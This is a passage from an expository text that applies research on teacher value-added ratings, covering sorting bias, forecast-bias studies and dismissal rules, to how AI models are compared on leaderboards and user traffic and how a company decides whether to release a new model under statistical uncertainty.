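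The study is about teaching, but any company that can observe results can make the same check. Suppose a software firm uses an AI judge to compare models for answering customers' questions. It can calibrate the judge on answers labelled by experienced staff, and it can also count how many customers come back with the same problem. If more customers come back after using the model the staff prefer, calibrating the judge to agree with the staff will only make the firm choose that model more consistently.

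## Comparing models that faced different cases

Once models are in use, they no longer share the same tasks, because each one answers whatever its own users send.

Sorting bias is the systematic error that arises when the units compared face different kinds of pupils, prompts or tasks. Suppose model A gets mostly hard prompts and model B mostly easy ones:

| | Success on easy prompts | Success on hard prompts | Easy prompts in its traffic | Overall success |
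|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 30% | 62% |
| Model B | 85% | 45% | 80% | 77% |

A's overall rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 percent, and B's is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77 percent. B leads by 15 points, although A is 5 points better on both kinds of prompt and would lead by 5 points on any shared mix. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A company that chose between the models by their overall rates would keep B, the worse model.

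More traffic would shrink the standard error but leave the 15-point gap.

The company can fix the comparison by looking at easy and hard prompts separately, if it knows which are which. Suppose it has only an automatic classifier that labels 80 percent of each kind correctly. The success rates within each label would then be:

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 54% |
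| Model B | 83% | 65% |

B still looks better in both groups. About 37 percent of the prompts labelled easy in A's traffic are really hard, compared with 6 percent in B's. Weighting the two labels equally cuts B's lead from 15 points to about 9, which removes less than a third of the bias. Value-added models adjust for pupils' earlier test scores in the same way. Those scores are an imperfect measure of what a pupil brings to the class, and researchers argued for a decade about how much bias remains after adjusting for them.

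### Why more years of data don't remove it

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, splits a teacher's adjusted result for one year into four parts:

measured result = teacher's effect + permanent sorting + this year's sorting + noise

Permanent sorting is the part that recurs. If a school thinks one teacher is good with hyperactive pupils, it may give that teacher several of them every year. A value-added model that doesn't adjust for hyperactivity will then rate the teacher too low every year. The last two parts change from year to year, and include an unusually well-prepared class and a dog barking on the day of the test.

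Averaging over several years reduces only the parts that change. As an invented example, let the variance of teachers' true effects be 1.0, the variance of permanent sorting 0.2, and the combined variance of the yearly parts 1.2, with all of them unrelated:

| Years of data | Reliability | Share of variation due to teachers' effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
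| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Reliability rises to 1 because permanent sorting is a lasting difference, even though it has nothing to do with teaching quality. Shrinkage doesn't remove this difference either, since it corrects only for noise.

### Rothstein's test and the first reply

Permanent sorting is hard to detect because it looks like a teacher's effect. *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (Rothstein, 2008) looked for it by using three common value-added models to estimate fifth-grade teachers' effects on fourth-grade gains. A model that isolates teachers' effects should give an estimate of zero, because the pupils had not yet met those teachers. All three models gave large estimates in North Carolina's data.

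The likely explanation is that schools use pupils' earlier progress, or something related to it, to assign them to classes. This can distort ratings because pupils who make unusually large gains one year tend to make smaller gains the next. A teacher who regularly gets such pupils would look worse than they are.

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, replied that a value-added model can fail the Rothstein test and still rate teachers correctly. In some places, for example, spring test results arrive too late for the autumn class lists, so schools may use results from the year before. When they do, a pupil's next teacher depends on those older scores. But if the older scores affect later learning only through the most recent score, which the model already adjusts for, the ratings are unbiased.

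To check this, Goldhaber and Chaplin simulated 800 teachers with known effects and 16,000 pupils. In the table, a statistic above 1.11 means that the test found a problem at the usual 5 percent standard. The last column is the correlation between estimated and true effects, corrected for noise:

| How the simulated schools formed classes | Rothstein's test | Direct test for bias | Correlation with true effects |
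|---|---|---|---|
| By scores from the last two years | 8.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| By keeping classmates together, with teachers assigned at random | 2.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| By an unmeasured trait that also affects scores | 1.00 | 3.34 | 0.60 |

Rothstein's test falsely indicated bias in the first two cases, including one where teachers were randomly assigned, and missed serious bias in the third. Rothstein had accepted that the test could err in both directions. Its results were good evidence that schools sort pupils, but they couldn't show how much the sorting distorted the ratings.

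### Experiments, and teachers who change schools

The most direct way to measure the distortion is to rate teachers in ordinary years and then give them classes at random. Suppose the ratings predict that one teacher's pupils will outscore another's by 10 points. If the difference with random classes is only 9 points, the forecast bias is 10 percent. In general,

forecast bias = 1 − (actual difference / predicted difference)

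*Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, by Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, summarises two experiments of this kind. In 2008 Kane and Staiger reported on 78 pairs of Los Angeles teachers. The teachers in each pair taught the same grade at the same school and received their class lists at random. The predictions were right on average, but with a margin of error of 35 percent either way. In 2013 Kane and three colleagues reported similar results for 1,591 teachers in six districts, with a margin of 20 percent. Both experiments made large forecast biases unlikely, but neither could rule out a bias of 15 percent.

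Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, were able to use much more data by treating ordinary staff changes as a substitute for an experiment. If a highly rated fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next fourth grade should score lower, by an amount the ratings predict. Chetty and colleagues compared the average scores of whole grades from one year to the next, so it didn't matter which pupils within the grade got which teacher. The method assumes that the pupils aren't changing at the same time. It would give the wrong answer if, say, schools in improving neighbourhoods attracted both better-prepared pupils and better-rated teachers.

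In New York City's records, which cover more than 18 million tests, the forecast bias was 2.6 percent, with an upper limit of about 9 percent. Ratings that adjusted only for a pupil's own earlier scores had a forecast bias of about 5 percent, while ratings that left those scores out had a bias of more than 40 percent. So a good measure of how pupils already differ, unlike the crude labels in the example above, can remove most of the bias.

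Bacher-Hicks and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven years of data from Los Angeles. Scores changed by 1.03 points for every point of change the ratings predicted, give or take about 9 percent. Teachers differed more in effectiveness there than in New York, so sorting could also have been a larger problem, but the forecasts were about as accurate.

### The 2017 exchange

In a 2017 paper, Rothstein reproduced the New York result with data from North Carolina and then questioned the method. If staff changes were as good as random, schools that gained better-rated fifth-grade teachers should not also have tended to receive pupils who had done better in fourth grade. But for every point of predicted improvement, the incoming pupils' fourth-grade scores were 0.14 points higher. Subtracting that difference reduced the actual improvement per predicted point from 1.03 points to 0.89.

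Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing classrooms. The method needs ratings from other years, so the New York team had left out teachers who lacked such ratings, along with their pupils. A comparison of whole grades removes sorting within the grade only if it includes every class. When Rothstein put the missing classes back and gave their teachers an assumed rating, the estimate was about 0.90. His preferred figure was around 0.85, which is a forecast bias of 15 percent.

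Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, answered both points. Ratings come from past test scores, so comparing the two partly compares the data with themselves. A teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade may even have taught the same pupils the year before. Leaving out such teachers cut the link between ratings and past scores in New York from 0.17 to 0.05, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the forecasts stayed about as accurate. They also argued that filling in missing ratings introduces errors that make the bias look larger. When they kept only grades with no missing ratings, they found no forecast bias.

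A separate simulation in *Using Lagged Outcomes to Evaluate Bias in Value-Added Models* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2016) showed how strong this false link can be. The simulated ratings were unbiased by design, but lucky years raised scores in several grades at once. A lucky year therefore raised both the sixth-grade teachers' ratings and the earlier scores of the pupils they were about to teach. Each extra point of rating was associated with 0.7 points of extra past progress, although an unbiased rating would seem to imply zero.

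Shared test data can't fully explain the link, because Rothstein also found it with characteristics such as race and eligibility for free lunches. Chetty and colleagues replied that this link was small, and that similar checks in New York, using parents' income, had found no link. The two sides never agreed on what the results meant, but their estimates weren't far apart. According to Chetty and colleagues, every study of this type, including Rothstein's, attributed at least 86 percent of the predicted differences between teachers to the teachers themselves.

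Forecasts can be right on average while many individual ratings are wrong. If schools tend to give their best teachers harder pupils, strong teachers look weaker than they are and weak ones look stronger, which narrows the spread of the ratings. Other sorting widens the spread, so the two effects can cancel. If the correlation between teachers' true effects and their sorting errors is −0.3, and the errors are typically 0.3 times as large as the differences between teachers, the forecast bias is exactly zero even though the individual errors remain.

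Rothstein cites an estimate of −0.3 for this correlation in North Carolina. Combined with a forecast bias of 15 percent, it implies that the variance of sorting errors is nearly 35 percent of the variance of teachers' true effects. The figure would be 10 to 20 percent if the correlation were zero. Chetty and colleagues agreed that errors in individual ratings matter when the concern is misclassified teachers, but noted that their design doesn't measure them. This gap is important for a teacher facing dismissal, who has to worry about the error in one rating, whereas a district can use the forecast bias to estimate the average gain from a policy.

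### Teachers' "effects" on height

*Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021) applied common value-added models to pupils' height, another outcome that teachers can't influence. It used records of more than 360,000 New York pupils in fourth and fifth grade. Among fourth-graders, a teacher one standard deviation above average seemed to add 0.22 standard deviations to pupils' height, or about 0.65 inches. The corresponding figures were 0.29 for maths and 0.26 for English.

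The evidence points mostly to noise rather than sorting. Schools did not group pupils by their earlier height, and a teacher's "effect" on height in one year barely predicted the effect in the next, whereas permanent sorting would have produced similar results each year. The false effects were also larger than random allocation of pupils would produce, so something affected whole classes at once. Possibly the school staff who recorded the heights measured some classes differently from others.

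When Bitler and colleagues used several years of data to separate lasting effects from one-off classroom events, teachers' apparent effects on students' height disappeared. More years of data therefore solve this problem, but districts often rate teachers on a single year, when the same kind of classroom noise can be mistaken for good or bad teaching.

The studies leave different possibilities open:

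| Design | What a clean result supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rothstein's test | Schools did not sort pupils on the past scores examined | Bias from sorting on other traits |
| Random assignment within schools | Ratings predict differences correctly on average | Errors in individual ratings, unfair comparisons between schools, and biases within the margin of error |
| Staff changes | The same, with a smaller margin of error | Errors in individual ratings, and changes in pupils that coincide with changes in staff |
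| Height | The model doesn't invent lasting effects on height | Sorting on traits that affect learning but not height |

### Where AI comparisons are sorted

User traffic is probably the most obvious example. People who can choose between a fast, cheap model and a slow, expensive one tend to save the expensive one for hard work. The expensive model may then have a lower success rate, even though it is better, because it gets harder tasks. A model that sells well to law firms will also get different prompts from one that sells well to schools.

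A router can do the sorting instead of users. This program sends each prompt to one of several models, often by estimating how hard the prompt is. Research on teachers offers a hint about how to adjust for this sorting. In *Sending Teacher Value-Added into Tailspin*, Guarino, Ham and colleagues (2013) simulated schools that sorted pupils into classes. Two standard corrections for test error worked well when the schools sorted by true ability, which no real school can see, but produced biased teacher ratings when they sorted by actual scores, which contain errors.

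A fair comparison should account for the information that the person or program used to assign the prompts. Suppose a router picks a model from its own difficulty estimate plus some random variation. Prompts with the same estimate are then equally hard on average, whichever model they went to, so the company can compare the models fairly by matching prompts on that estimate, even if it is crude. Matching on a more accurate but still imperfect measure made afterwards could leave some bias, so it makes sense to save the router's estimate for every prompt. Matching also requires each model to get some prompts at each level of difficulty. If the router sends every hard prompt to A, the traffic contains no evidence about how B would handle them.

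Public agent leaderboards have another selection problem, because submitters choose the software that runs the model. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, therefore treats each entry as a score for a model and its setup together. If skilled teams prefer a certain model, their engineering raises its scores. Separating the model's effect from the software's requires running several models in the same software and each model in several kinds of software.

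Some entries also lack results for part of a benchmark. Huang counted 44 public submissions to tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. Of these, 34 had results for the retail tasks but only 18 for the banking tasks. A submitter who skips a difficult area can get a higher average than one who attempts everything. Even if nobody does this on purpose, the averages cover different tasks.

### Labelling which pairs can be compared

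Huang proposes a procedure that takes two entries at a time and asks whether the published results support a winner. The analyst first states which mix of tasks the comparison should represent, then calculates each entry's success rate for each kind of task and weights the rates by that mix. In the example at the start of this section, weighting easy and hard prompts equally would give A 70 percent and B 65 percent. Each pair then gets the first of these labels that applies:

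| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | At least one entry has no results for a kind of task in the stated mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert or official labels pick one winner, and an automatic judge picks the other |
| Underpowered | The interval for the gap includes zero, or the gap is smaller than 2 points |
| Target-sensitive | Changing from the benchmark's own mix to the stated mix clearly reverses the winner or moves the gap by more than 2 points |
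| Stable | None of the above |

In simulations with known answers, the procedure gave the right label in 96 to 100 percent of cases.

On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with expert verdicts, Huang compared four agents. The Llama agent had no runs on one group of tasks, so any ranking of all four across the full benchmark was unsupported. Huang then limited the comparison to the three groups that every agent had attempted and weighted them equally:

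| Agent | All its own results | Three shared groups, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18.1% | 15.4% |

Every score fell, but the order stayed the same. Four of the six pairs were stable and two were underpowered.

Every entry on SWE-bench Verified faces the same 500 tasks, but these come unevenly from 12 software projects, so the weight given to each project can still affect how entries compare. Huang weighted the projects equally and compared the ten highest-scoring entries. Of the 45 pairs, five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. After Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons at once, none of them could be settled from the data.

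Part of that uncertainty comes from the equal weights, which make a few tasks from a small project count as much as the many tasks from a large one. The interval for one of the two leading entries ran from 69.0 to 83.3 percent, about twice as wide as the usual interval for a score on 500 tasks. A buyer whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of projects would get a somewhat more decisive answer.

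Across the benchmarks, Huang found that close comparisons were more often unresolved than reversed. However, the procedure can adjust only for task types that the leaderboard records. If one agent's "web tasks" were harder than another's in some unrecorded way, the procedure could label the pair stable even though the order was wrong.

### Checking whether users are sorted

A company can apply Rothstein's idea to its own traffic, though this is an analogy that none of the education studies proposes. A model can't affect features of a prompt that were fixed before the model answered. If knowing which model received a prompt helps predict those features, the models are getting different kinds of prompts.

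Suitable features include the length, language and topic of the user's first message, the type of account and the time of day. Later messages don't qualify, because they depend on the model's replies. Even first messages can come to depend on the model, as people learn what it is good at and change what they ask. Those messages should then be treated as sorted when comparing models, whatever originally caused the difference.

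With millions of prompts, even trivial differences will be statistically significant, so the company also needs to know how much the sorting matters. It could run an unrelated model C on a sample of both models' prompts. Suppose C succeeds on 88 percent of easy prompts and 48 percent of hard ones:

- On A's traffic, C would score 0.3 × 88 + 0.7 × 48 = 60 percent.
- On B's traffic, C would score 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 48 = 80 percent.

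B's prompts are therefore 20 points easier for C. B leads A by only 15 points, which suggests that A is about 5 points better. This estimate is exactly right here because all three models score 40 points lower on hard prompts than on easy ones. If C's score dropped much less than A's and B's, the check would understate the effect of sorting.

The test has an advantage over the original because a company's logs record which model answered each prompt, so the company doesn't have to estimate it. Chetty and colleagues found that comparisons with past outcomes go wrong because teachers' ratings are estimated from test scores, and that they work when researchers directly observe what they are testing. The problem could return if the company used the same data to score the models and to judge how hard their prompts were. An AI judge that was unusually lenient for a week would then make a model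 look better and its prompts look easier.

The lessons from Goldhaber and Chaplin still apply. Models can get different prompts without biasing the comparison, if the company has adjusted for the differences that matter. And a check that finds no problem doesn't rule out sorting on something the company didn't record, such as how carefully a user will check the answer.

A company can also use the staff-change method. If a provider replaces one model with another for everybody on the same day, the company can compare all its traffic just before and just after. Excluding customers who left or switched models would repeat the problem of the missing classrooms. The comparison would still be misleading if the work changed that week, for example because a university term had started.

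The company can often run B on the prompts that A received. This completely removes the effect of sorting when each task is a single question and answer. It works less well for long conversations, because the user's second message was a reaction to A's first reply and might make no sense after B's. In that case, the company has to assign new conversations to the models at random to give both a fair sample.

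### Whether an order holds on a new mix of tasks

In the opening example, A was better on both kinds of prompt, so correcting for sorting gave the same winner on every mix. Often there is no such winner. Suppose A leads by 6 points on web tasks and trails by 8 on coding tasks, and 70 percent of a benchmark's tasks are web tasks. A's overall lead is

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.8 points

The lead disappears if web tasks make up 57 percent of the work, since 0.57 × 6 ≈ 0.43 × 8. A shift of about 13 percentage points in the mix is enough to change the winner. Huang recommends calculating this shift for each pair of models. A buyer can then compare it with the difference between the benchmark's mix and their own. If no kind of task favours B, no change in the mix can put B ahead.

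Sometimes the kinds of task don't fall into neat groups. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let a model's strength change gradually with features of the prompt. They start from the Bradley–Terry model used on Chatbot Arena, but replace each AI model's single strength with a line:

strength on a prompt = base strength + slope × feature of the prompt

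Suppose the feature is prompt length in thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and A's strength minus B's is 0.4 − 0.2 × length. On very short prompts, people would prefer A about 60 percent of the time. At 2,000 tokens the two would be tied, and at 4,000 people would prefer B about 60 percent of the time. A single ranking would mostly reflect how many short and long prompts the site's visitors typed.

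Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to about 55,000 votes and illustrated it with five older models. The estimated order changed with prompt length. They also calculated rank intervals for each length from pairwise comparisons, as Mogstad and colleagues did. The intervals were narrow for short prompts but widened as prompts got longer, until the votes were not enough to determine the order of several models. So the crossing points on their graph are less certain than they look. The straight line is also an assumption, and it is riskier for prompts much longer than most of the ones people voted on.

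Leaderboards vary in how much the mix matters. Huang found that equal weighting moved some SWE-bench scores by as much as 12 points. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 79.2 to 76.8 percent and TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8 to 78.0 percent, which reversed their order, though the data aren't sufficient to establish either order. On DataAgentBench, a test of answering questions from data, scores moved by up to 9.2 points, but the same entry stayed first. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, the largest change was 2.7 points, and all 66 comparisons among the top 12 entries were stable. That leaderboard publishes only aggregate results, so Huang couldn't calculate the uncertainty from individual tasks.

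School districts similarly need to know whether a good teacher in one school will be good in another. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues split each Los Angeles teacher's rating into the part based on the teacher's current school and the part added by data from other schools. A predicted difference of 1 point corresponded to an actual difference of 1.05 points for the first part and 0.82 for the second. The lower figure for the second part could mean that some skill doesn't transfer, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

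Glazerman and colleagues offered highly rated teachers large payments to move to low-income schools, and chose at random which of the volunteering schools would get the teachers. Achievement rose in the elementary schools but not in the middle schools. The researchers did not check whether the gains were as large as the ratings predicted, so the experiment shows only that highly rated teachers sometimes raised achievement in their new schools.

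Reweighting can't supply results for a kind of task the benchmark never included, so a firm that wants an agent to handle insurance claims in Portuguese will have to test the candidates on such claims.

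## Turning an uncertain score into a decision

Suppose a company tests a new model against its current one on the same 500 tasks. The new model leads by 1 point, and the standard error of the gap is 1.4 points. That lead could easily be luck. The company still has to release the new model or keep the old one, and either choice could leave its users with the worse model.

Education researchers disagreed about how to make this kind of choice. Some thought a district should act against a teacher only if the teacher's rating was statistically significantly below average. Others thought the district should act if the likely replacement would probably do better. Given its figures, the company would keep the old model under the first rule and release the new one under the second.

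### Acting only on a significant difference

*Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains* (Schochet and Chiang, 2010) estimates how often a test comparing teachers with the average would misclassify them, given realistic amounts of data. The test could flag a teacher who is really average (a false positive) or miss one who is really below average by about three months of learning in mathematics (a false negative). If a district sets its cut-off so that the two errors are equally likely, each happens about 35 percent of the time with one year of data and 25 percent with three.

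In the same study, the overall error rates are about 20 percent with one year of data and 10 percent with three. The higher rates are for borderline cases, such as a teacher who is exactly average or one who is only just weak enough to deserve a flag. The overall rates are lower because they include easier cases. Most average-or-better teachers are some way above average, so bad luck is less likely to push them below the cut-off. With one year of data, a district that wants to know what share of its average-or-better teachers it will flag should use the 20 percent rate, but a teacher who is exactly average has a 35 percent chance of being wrongly flagged.

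The share of flagged teachers who don't deserve it depends on how many teachers are weak, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose a district has 500 teachers who are average or better and 150 who are seriously weak. If both error rates are 20 percent, the district flags 100 of the first group and 120 of the second. Nearly half of the 220 flagged teachers are average or better.

The usual significance test allows far fewer false positives than this, mostly because it seldom flags anyone. If errors are normally distributed, Schochet and Chiang's borderline rates imply that a district that flags no more than 5 percent of exactly average teachers will miss about 80 percent of the borderline weak teachers with one year of data, and about 60 percent with three.

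### Comparing the teacher with the replacement

Staiger and Kane (2014) argue in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures* that the significance test answers the wrong question. A principal deciding whether to keep a teacher is choosing between that teacher and whoever would take over the class. The principal may know nothing about the replacement, but does know how good teachers usually are.

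They also object to judging ratings by how well one year predicts the next. Next year's rating has noise of its own, so even a perfect measure of a teacher's ability would predict it badly. A decision about keeping a teacher depends on how well this year's rating predicts the teacher's average over a whole career. If a teacher's true effect stays constant, that correlation is

correlation with career performance = √(year-to-year correlation)

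The correlation between teachers' ratings in different years is the reliability, which is the variance of true values divided by the variance of ratings. The correlation between one year's rating and the true value is the same ratio for standard deviations, so it is the square root of the reliability. A year-to-year correlation of 0.36 therefore implies a correlation of 0.6 between one year's rating and true career value. If teachers are sorted into quarters by one year's ratings, the difference in true value between the top and bottom quarters is 60 percent of what it would be if they were sorted by true value.

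The square root is a fairer measure of how useful a rating is for choosing whom to keep, but it doesn't make the ratings any less noisy. With a correlation of 0.6, one year's rating still accounts for only 36 percent of the variation in career performance.

Staiger and Kane checked this in three large districts with six to nine years of ratings per teacher. In the first district, they took the mathematics teachers who ranked in the bottom quarter on a single year and looked at where their career averages fell. The last column shows a replacement drawn at random from all the teachers:

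| Quarter for career average | Teachers in the bottom quarter for one year | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 55% | 25% |
| Second | 27% | 25% |
| Third | 13% | 25% |
| Top | 5% | 25% |

On these figures, a principal who is afraid of losing an excellent teacher has more reason to replace a low-rated teacher than to keep one, because the replacement is five times as likely to be excellent. Across the three districts and two subjects, between 1 and 8 percent of the low-rated teachers reached the top quarter.

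The replacement may be a beginner, and pupils of first-year teachers typically fall 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations behind similar pupils. Staiger and Kane predicted that pupils of teachers in the bottom quarter would fall about 0.10 behind, so replacing those teachers with beginners would gain only 0.02 to 0.04 in the first year. The gain would approach 0.10 after two or three years, as the beginners became average teachers.

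They therefore propose keeping only teachers whose expected career performance is better than a typical beginner's. About a quarter of teachers would fail this standard on one year of data, but the significance test would remove almost none of them. Even the average teacher in the bottom 1 percent had a 95 percent interval that included the district average. At the 10th percentile, teachers' ratings were not significantly below average, yet more than three-quarters of these teachers had careers worse than the average beginner's first year.

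Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers* makes the related argument that the two errors harm different people. A false positive harms a good teacher who loses a job, while a false negative harms pupils for as long as the weak teacher stays. (Brookings uses the two labels the other way round because it counts an effective teacher as a "positive".) Moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other.

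Brookings also compares the ratings with what a district would use instead. Researchers simulated laying off enough fourth- and fifth-grade teachers in New York City to save 5 percent of the budget. Layoffs by seniority removed teachers at every level of effectiveness, while layoffs by value-added removed the least effective. Principals' ratings did better than seniority but worse than value-added. The simulation measured effectiveness by test-score gains, which favored value-added, but a district that has to lay off teachers must still choose a rule.

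### Problems with the replacement argument

The teachers in Staiger and Kane's data all had at least six years of ratings. So the random replacement in the table is also someone who will stay that long, and a district can't identify such people when it hires. If weaker teachers tend to leave early, a new hire's chance of reaching the top quarter is below 25 percent. But the sample also leaves out low-rated teachers who did badly and quit, so it may make the low-rated group look better than it was. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

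The career average also includes the year of the original rating, so some of the same luck affects both. In the first district, mathematics ratings correlated at 0.42 from one year to the next, and the square root of 0.42 is 0.65. Staiger and Kane found a correlation of exactly 0.65 between one year's rating and the career average, and took this as support for the formula. But with about seven years of data and a constant true effect, the shared year should have raised the correlation to about 0.71. In all six combinations of district and subject, the observed correlation was lower than this kind of calculation predicts, probably because teachers' effectiveness changes over time.

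If we work backwards from the 0.65, one year's rating would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of the other years. That weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, because at that correlation about 7 percent of the bottom quarter would reach the top quarter, which is still far below 25 percent.

Stable ratings are weak evidence that the ratings are right when the later rating includes the earlier data. In the second district, Staiger and Kane found that 71 percent of mathematics teachers in the bottom quarter after one year were still there when two years were averaged, and only 5 percent had risen into the top half. They conclude that a district that averages its data won't keep reversing its judgments of teachers. But the first year makes up half of the two-year average, so even if the ratings were pure noise, about 60 percent of those teachers would stay in the bottom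 quarter and 12.5 percent would rise into the top half.

The argument also requires unbiased ratings. If a teacher were always assigned stronger or weaker students, the teacher's rating and career average would be distorted in the same direction, so the two would agree even though both were wrong.

Finally, the policy may change who applies to be a replacement. Rothstein (2015), in *Teacher Quality Policy When Supply Matters*, simulated a labour market in which people consider the risk of dismissal when deciding whether to teach. Granting tenure to fewer teachers improved the workforce, but only if districts also raised salaries substantially. Rothstein cautioned that the best policy depended on poorly understood features of the labour market, and Brookings also called the effects on who enters teaching largely speculative.

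A company replacing a model avoids some of these problems because it can test the actual replacement. Models also don't decide whether to apply, though customers may hesitate to build on a provider's models if it often withdraws them. Bias from a judge or prompt format remains a problem.

### How sure a company needs to be

Let p be the probability that the new model is really better. Releasing it brings a gain G if it is better and a loss L if it is worse, compared with keeping the old model. The expected benefit of a release is

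p × G − (1 − p) × L

The company should release the model if this is above zero, which happens when

p > L / (L + G)

In the example at the start of this section, the lead is 1 point and the standard error is 1.4, so the lead is about 0.71 standard errors. If the company had no reason before the test to favour either model, the chance that the new one is better is the share of a bell curve below 0.71, or about 76 percent.

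If a bad release would cost as much as a good one would gain, the company needs a probability above 50 percent and should release the model. If a bad release would cost nine times as much, it needs 9/10, or 90 percent, and should keep the old one. The table gives the required probability for several ratios, along with the lead needed to reach it when the standard error is 1.4:

| Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Lead needed |
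|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Any lead |
| 3 times | 75% | 0.95 points |
| 9 times | 90% | 1.8 points |
| 19 times | 95% | 2.3 points |
| 39 times | 97.5% | 2.8 points |

The last row is the usual significance test, which requires a lead of about two standard errors. A company that always insists on significance is therefore acting as though a bad release costs 39 times what a good one gains. Staiger and Kane's rule is close to the first row, because a principal who follows it replaces a teacher once the odds favour the replacement. They accept that dismissing a good teacher has extra costs, such as lower morale and legal disputes, but don't think these costs are overwhelmingly larger than the cost of keeping a poor teacher. So much of the dispute over the two rules is really about the size of L and G, which no value-added model estimates. (Neither Staiger and Kane nor Schochet and Chiang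 put it this way.)

A company that needs 90 percent can also run more tests. With four times as many tasks, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. If the lead is still 1 point, the probability rises to about 92 percent and the release goes ahead. But the lead will almost certainly change. Given the first 500 tasks, the chance that another 1,500 will raise the probability to 90 percent is only slightly better than even. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on what they cost and how much the company loses by waiting.

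The formula treats all good releases as equally good and all bad ones as equally bad. This works when it matters only whether the new model is better, but often the size of the difference matters more. Suppose each point of decline does k times as much harm as a point of improvement does good. With a 1-point lead and a standard error of 1.4, releasing the new model is then the better choice if k is below about 6. Under the simpler formula, the loss from a bad release can be only about 3 times the gain from a good one. The limit is higher here because a new model that turns out to be worse will probably be only slightly worse. At k = 9, keeping the old model is still the better choice.

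### What changes the probability

The 76 percent figure was calculated without any prior expectation about the new model, but a company usually has a record of earlier releases. Suppose earlier candidates were on average no better than the models they were meant to replace, and the true differences had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The new model's expected lead then shrinks from 1 point to 0.5, and the probability that it is better falls to 69 percent. If earlier candidates had instead improved on the old model by 1 point on average, with the same spread, the probability would be 84 percent. A company that required a probability of 75 percent would deploy the new model in the second case but not in the first.

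If the new model was the highest scorer of ten checkpoints, 76 percent is too high because of the winner's curse. A retest on new tasks would give a fairer estimate.

Errors that repeat also lower the probability. If prompt format typically shifts the gap by 2 points either way, the total error is about 2.4 points and the probability drops to 66 percent. Quadrupling the number of tasks would raise it only to 68 percent, so the company would learn more by trying several formats.

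L and G are harder to estimate than p. They might include lost customers, hours of staff time and harm to people who never chose to use the model, and people in the company will value these differently. Still, the company needs only a rough ratio of L to G. If everyone's estimate of L is between one and three times G, a probability of 76 percent is enough for all of them, and they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the estimates range from two to twenty times G, the decision depends on whose estimate the company uses, and testing the model on more tasks may not resolve that.

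### Decisions that can be undone

The loss from a bad release depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a worse model would cost the company nine times the potential gain if it stayed in use for six months, with the damage spread evenly over that time. If the company noticed the problem and restored the old model after two weeks, the loss would be 9 × 2/26, or about 0.7 times the gain. The probability needed would fall from 90 percent to

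0.7 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 41 percent

Trying the new model would then be reasonable even if it was slightly more likely to be worse than better, because a better model would stay in use much longer than a worse one.

This works only if the company notices the failure. If it has an even chance of spotting the problem within two weeks and otherwise keeps the model for the full six months, the expected loss is about 4.8 times the gain and the company needs a probability of 83 percent. Live results are noisy too, and a 1-point decline may be as hard to detect in two weeks of traffic as it was on the benchmark. A sharp rise in complaints is easier to notice, so the ability to restore the old model protects a company much better against large failures than against small ones.

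Some damage remains after the company restores the old model. A customer who acted on bad medical advice can't undo it, and nobody can recall published weights. In such cases, the company should use the full loss in the formula, even if it could switch its own servers back quickly.

### Selecting a model, and retiring one

If a buyer has no current model to keep as the default, and two models cost the same and would fit the job equally well, the buyer should choose the one with the higher expected performance. This holds even if the lead is tiny, because choosing at random would be no better. A significance test that puts both models in the same tier can't settle the choice, because the buyer still needs one of them.

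Models rarely cost the same, and a small difference in price can outweigh a small lead in score. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 tasks a month, and each failure costs it $5 in staff time. A 1-point lead would prevent 100 failures a month and save $500, or 5 cents per task. If shrinkage cuts the expected lead to half a point, the saving falls to 2.5 cents per task. A better-scoring model that costs 10 cents more per task isn't worth choosing in either case.

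Real prices can differ by much more than that. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A task with 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost 80 cents. A fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly, costs twice as much. The firm in the example would pay an extra 80 cents per task for speed, 16 times what it would save from a 1-point lead. That could be sensible if customers are waiting for an answer, but not for work that runs overnight.

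Some requirements rule out a model whatever its rank. In June 2026, Mowshowitz thought in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 was very obviously the best model, apart from certain restrictions. One restriction required customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A hospital whose rules forbid this should drop the model before looking at any scores.

Retiring a model adds a switching cost, which the company and its customers pay whether or not the new model is better. If this cost is S, the condition becomes

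p > (L + S) / (L + G)

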